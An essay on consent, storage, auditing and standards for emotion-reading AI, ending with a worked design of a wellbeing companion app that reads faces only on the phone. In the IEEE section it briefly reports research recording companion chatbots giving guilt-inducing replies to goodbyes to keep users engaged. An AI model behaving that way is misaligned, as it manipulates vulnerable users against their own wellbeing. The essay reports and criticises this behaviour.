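Hirevue gives job applicants a working alternative to AI scoring. Applicants see a statement explaining where and why the company uses AI, and if they opt out, a recruiter scores their answers on the same rating scale. They may still worry that refusing will count against them. A companion app doesn't decide who gets a job, so its provider can let users refuse with almost no disadvantage.

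Consent should also be reversible. Microsoft requires that customers who offer synthetic voices let people remove their recordings from the training data and from the voice model. A provider that trained models on users' faces would need a similar rule. Removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult, so it is easier not to train on users' faces.

Users can forget what they agreed to months earlier, so the provider should display a sign whenever the system is reading their emotions. A light on a robot can also warn guests, if they can see it and know what it means. *Feeling Machines* (2025) recommends reminding users at intervals that they are talking to a machine without emotions. That may discourage misplaced trust, but Cao and colleagues' interviews suggest that it wouldn't make people much more careful. A notice that the software is reading the user's face is more useful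 for privacy. Published tests of such signs, or of consent screens for emotion reading, are hard to find.

### Showing people their readings

Letting users see and correct their readings may be a weak safeguard. Someone who sees the label "angry" can object to it, but the available evidence suggests that people may believe the label instead.

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three emotional events while watching a "mood meter". The meter moved at random each time someone typed a word of more than four letters, but participants were told that an intelligent algorithm was judging how positive their writing was. The median participant rated it 5 out of 7 for accuracy, or "slightly accurate". Several tested it by typing words such as "father" and watching the needle, and still found it convincing. Three wrote as if the meter could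 detect how they really felt, beyond what their words expressed.

The sample was tiny, and the researchers adjusted the system between sessions with the first four participants. But they also cite an earlier experiment in which software inferred people's personalities from their social media posts, and participants hesitated to correct the results even when they disagreed. A correction button may therefore remove only a small share of the errors.

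Emotion readings can also upset users. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatch users, found that people sometimes worried when the data suggested a worse state than they felt, while a few who felt bad thought that a more positive reading invalidated their emotions. *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies* reports that people found even accurate inferences uncomfortable and a threat to their agency. It recommends ambiguity as a design principle, which conflicts with showing users everything.

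A provider could ease the conflict by showing readings only when the user asks for them and phrasing them as guesses about her appearance. It could also discard every reading she does not confirm, so that a user too hesitant to object doesn't end up with a false record.

### Storage, reuse and vulnerable users

A provider should store no emotion readings by default, since it can't misuse or lose data it doesn't keep. A user who wants a mood diary can turn one on and keep it on her phone.

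A ban on using the readings for advertising, employment or insurance should hold even if a user ticks a box allowing these uses. Whoever buys the readings would often have power over her, as her boss does, and she can't foresee what they will do. A privacy policy is a weak place for this promise because the company can rewrite it. A stronger version would be a term in the user's contract that requires the company, and any later owner, to delete the readings before any change of purpose.

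Children need more protection because they can't judge what they are giving away. Hernandez and colleagues warn that a toy that senses a child's emotions to prolong play could hijack the child's attention. Adults in distress also struggle to weigh a consent request, so an app should ask for consent on an ordinary day and never while someone is crying. Microsoft's code forbids customers from exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. That list omits loneliness and grief, although a companion app will have lonely and grieving users every day.

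### Tests, audits and standards

A provider should test its system by comparing its readings with what people like its customers report feeling, because error rates differ greatly between groups and settings. Hernandez and colleagues want developers to tell users which people and activities the system supports. For example, a provider that has tested a companion only on students at desks shouldn't claim that it works for an 80-year-old in a dim kitchen.

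Outside audits help only if they examine the right thing. In 2021 HireVue published an audit that concluded its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors had examined one assessment for early-career applicants as a representative case. HireVue's 2026 customer guide still quotes this conclusion, though it also lists two further audits.

Cao and colleagues propose auditing how companion chatbots behave. An auditor could check whether a chatbot asks for unnecessary details when a user wants only comfort, keeps probing after she declines, or brings up something sensitive from another context. Springer and colleagues would have a regulator do the auditing, much as inspectors check shops' weighing scales.

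The main voluntary standards come from the IEEE, an international engineering association. IEEE 7014, published in June 2024, deals with "emulated empathy" and covers systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotional states, with or without a camera. On 12 February 2026, the IEEE approved an extension, IEEE 7014.1, for general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants and similar partners (IEEE, 2026).

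The extension contains 29 recommended practices, according to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*. They cover manipulation, emotional dependency, children, crises and privacy, including that of emotional and biometric signals. One aim is to design for users' wellbeing rather than time spent in the app, which would rule out the guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

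Companies can ignore both standards, but the lab hopes that regulators and courts will cite the extension as evidence of reasonable design, which would give it some indirect force. Andrew McStay, who runs the lab and chaired the group that wrote the extension, argues in *Emulated Empathy* (2025) for combining such voluntary rules with regulation, so he doesn't expect the standard to be enough. No published study yet shows whether users of products that follow the extension are better off.

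### Can consent work here at all?

Some critics think better consent screens can't solve the problem, partly because users don't know what they are agreeing to. Latif, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Based Emotion Recognition*, warn that these systems can infer, without a person's knowledge, information about her health, thoughts or feelings that she might not want to share. That happened in Google's smile study, even though the participants had consented to research.

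Consent also goes out of date, which adds to Prégent's objection to continuous reading. Bryant and Howard, who favour consent in many cases, accept that a robot in a changing environment would have to keep renewing it. Users would find requests every few minutes unbearable, but a yearly request would be too infrequent to keep their consent current.

A company can also use consent as an excuse. It designs the product, knows its error rates and profits from it, yet the user becomes responsible because she pressed a button. A partner who walks into view of the camera hasn't consented.

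The usual reply is that these objections apply to open-ended consent. If emotion reading runs only during one call, stays on the phone and changes only an avatar's face, a company can explain it briefly, and a user who regrets agreeing has lost very little. Consent works much less well for a stored log, because the consequences of keeping one depend on later analyses and future owners.

Refusing to accept anyone's consent would arguably be paternalistic, since some adults want a companion that notices when they look tired and may fully understand the risks. This is a good argument against banning such products, but it doesn't justify relying on consent alone. Hospitals have to employ competent surgeons even though patients consent to surgery. Similarly, limits on storage and resale can protect users who agreed carelessly without taking anything away from the rest.

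Consent is weakest when users can't easily leave, as with employees whose company supplies the app and, arguably, people who have come to depend on an AI companion. For these users, the safer policy is not to read their emotions.

### A wellbeing companion, decision by decision

Suppose a small company is designing a wellbeing companion for adults. Twice a week, the user has a 20-minute video call with an avatar that asks how things are going. The company wants to read her face to follow her mood over the months, detect a crisis, and make the avatar more responsive.

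The provider can quickly rule out the first purpose, following the user's mood, as a reason to read her face. The app can ask her to rate her week from 0 to 10, and her answer is a better measure of how she feels than an emotion label inferred from video.

Crisis detection is harder to give up, because a user who says she is fine may look desperate. Suppose that 20 in 10,000 calls involve a real crisis, and that the software catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other calls. It would find 12 crises and raise 499 false alarms, so about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously, and hundreds of users would get an alarming message because of how their faces look. The company decides to respond to what users say, show them a helpline's details, and offer to connect them with a person.

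The remaining use is to set the avatar's expression. An error here does little harm, since a user can ignore a sympathetic look she didn't need. The company should first build a version that responds to words alone, then test whether adding the camera improves it. The same kind of comparison led HireVue to drop facial analysis. If users can't tell the difference, the company should remove the camera. The test might instead show a small benefit that some users like.

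The company also needs to know how often a concerned look is justified. During the pilot, the app stops at random moments and asks volunteers how they feel. If it asked only after the software had detected sadness, the question itself would reveal the reading. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, the company needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

cases. With *p* near one half and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 97 cases in which the software has detected sadness. If it does so at one random moment in 20, the company has to ask about 1,940 people once each. It would need as many again for a separate figure for users over 70. A company that can't afford this can still offer the feature, but shouldn't claim that it recognises sadness.

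Emotion reading is off by default. The avatar doesn't need the camera for anything else, so the app requests access only if the user turns the feature on, either for one call or for all calls. The model runs on her phone, and the app deletes each emotion label as soon as the avatar's face has moved in response. An icon stays on the screen while the feature is on. Tapping it shows the current guess, such as "you may look sad", and a button to turn the feature off. If a second person's face appears, the app pauses emotion reading until that person leaves.

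The company doesn't accept children. It looks for a way to check age without the camera, because a camera check would analyse the face of everyone who signs up, including people who never wanted emotion reading. When an employer asks to buy the app for its staff, the company sells a version without emotion reading and sends the employer an invoice but no data about the staff. Once a year, an outside auditor inspects what the app sends from the phone and tests whether the companion keeps asking for camera access after users have refused it.

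| | Collected | Kept | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | Every call | Deleted after the call, unless the user turns on the companion's memory | The company's servers during the call |
| Weekly mood rating | If she answers | On her phone until she deletes it | The user |
| Camera picture | Only while the reading is on | Not kept | Nobody; the phone analyses it |
| Emotion label | Only while the reading is on | Erased after the avatar responds | The user, if she taps the icon |

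Before the user switches the feature on, the app shows this text: "Your phone will use the camera to guess whether you look upset, so that the avatar's face can respond. The guess is often wrong. It never leaves your phone, and we don't keep it. Everything else works the same if you say no."
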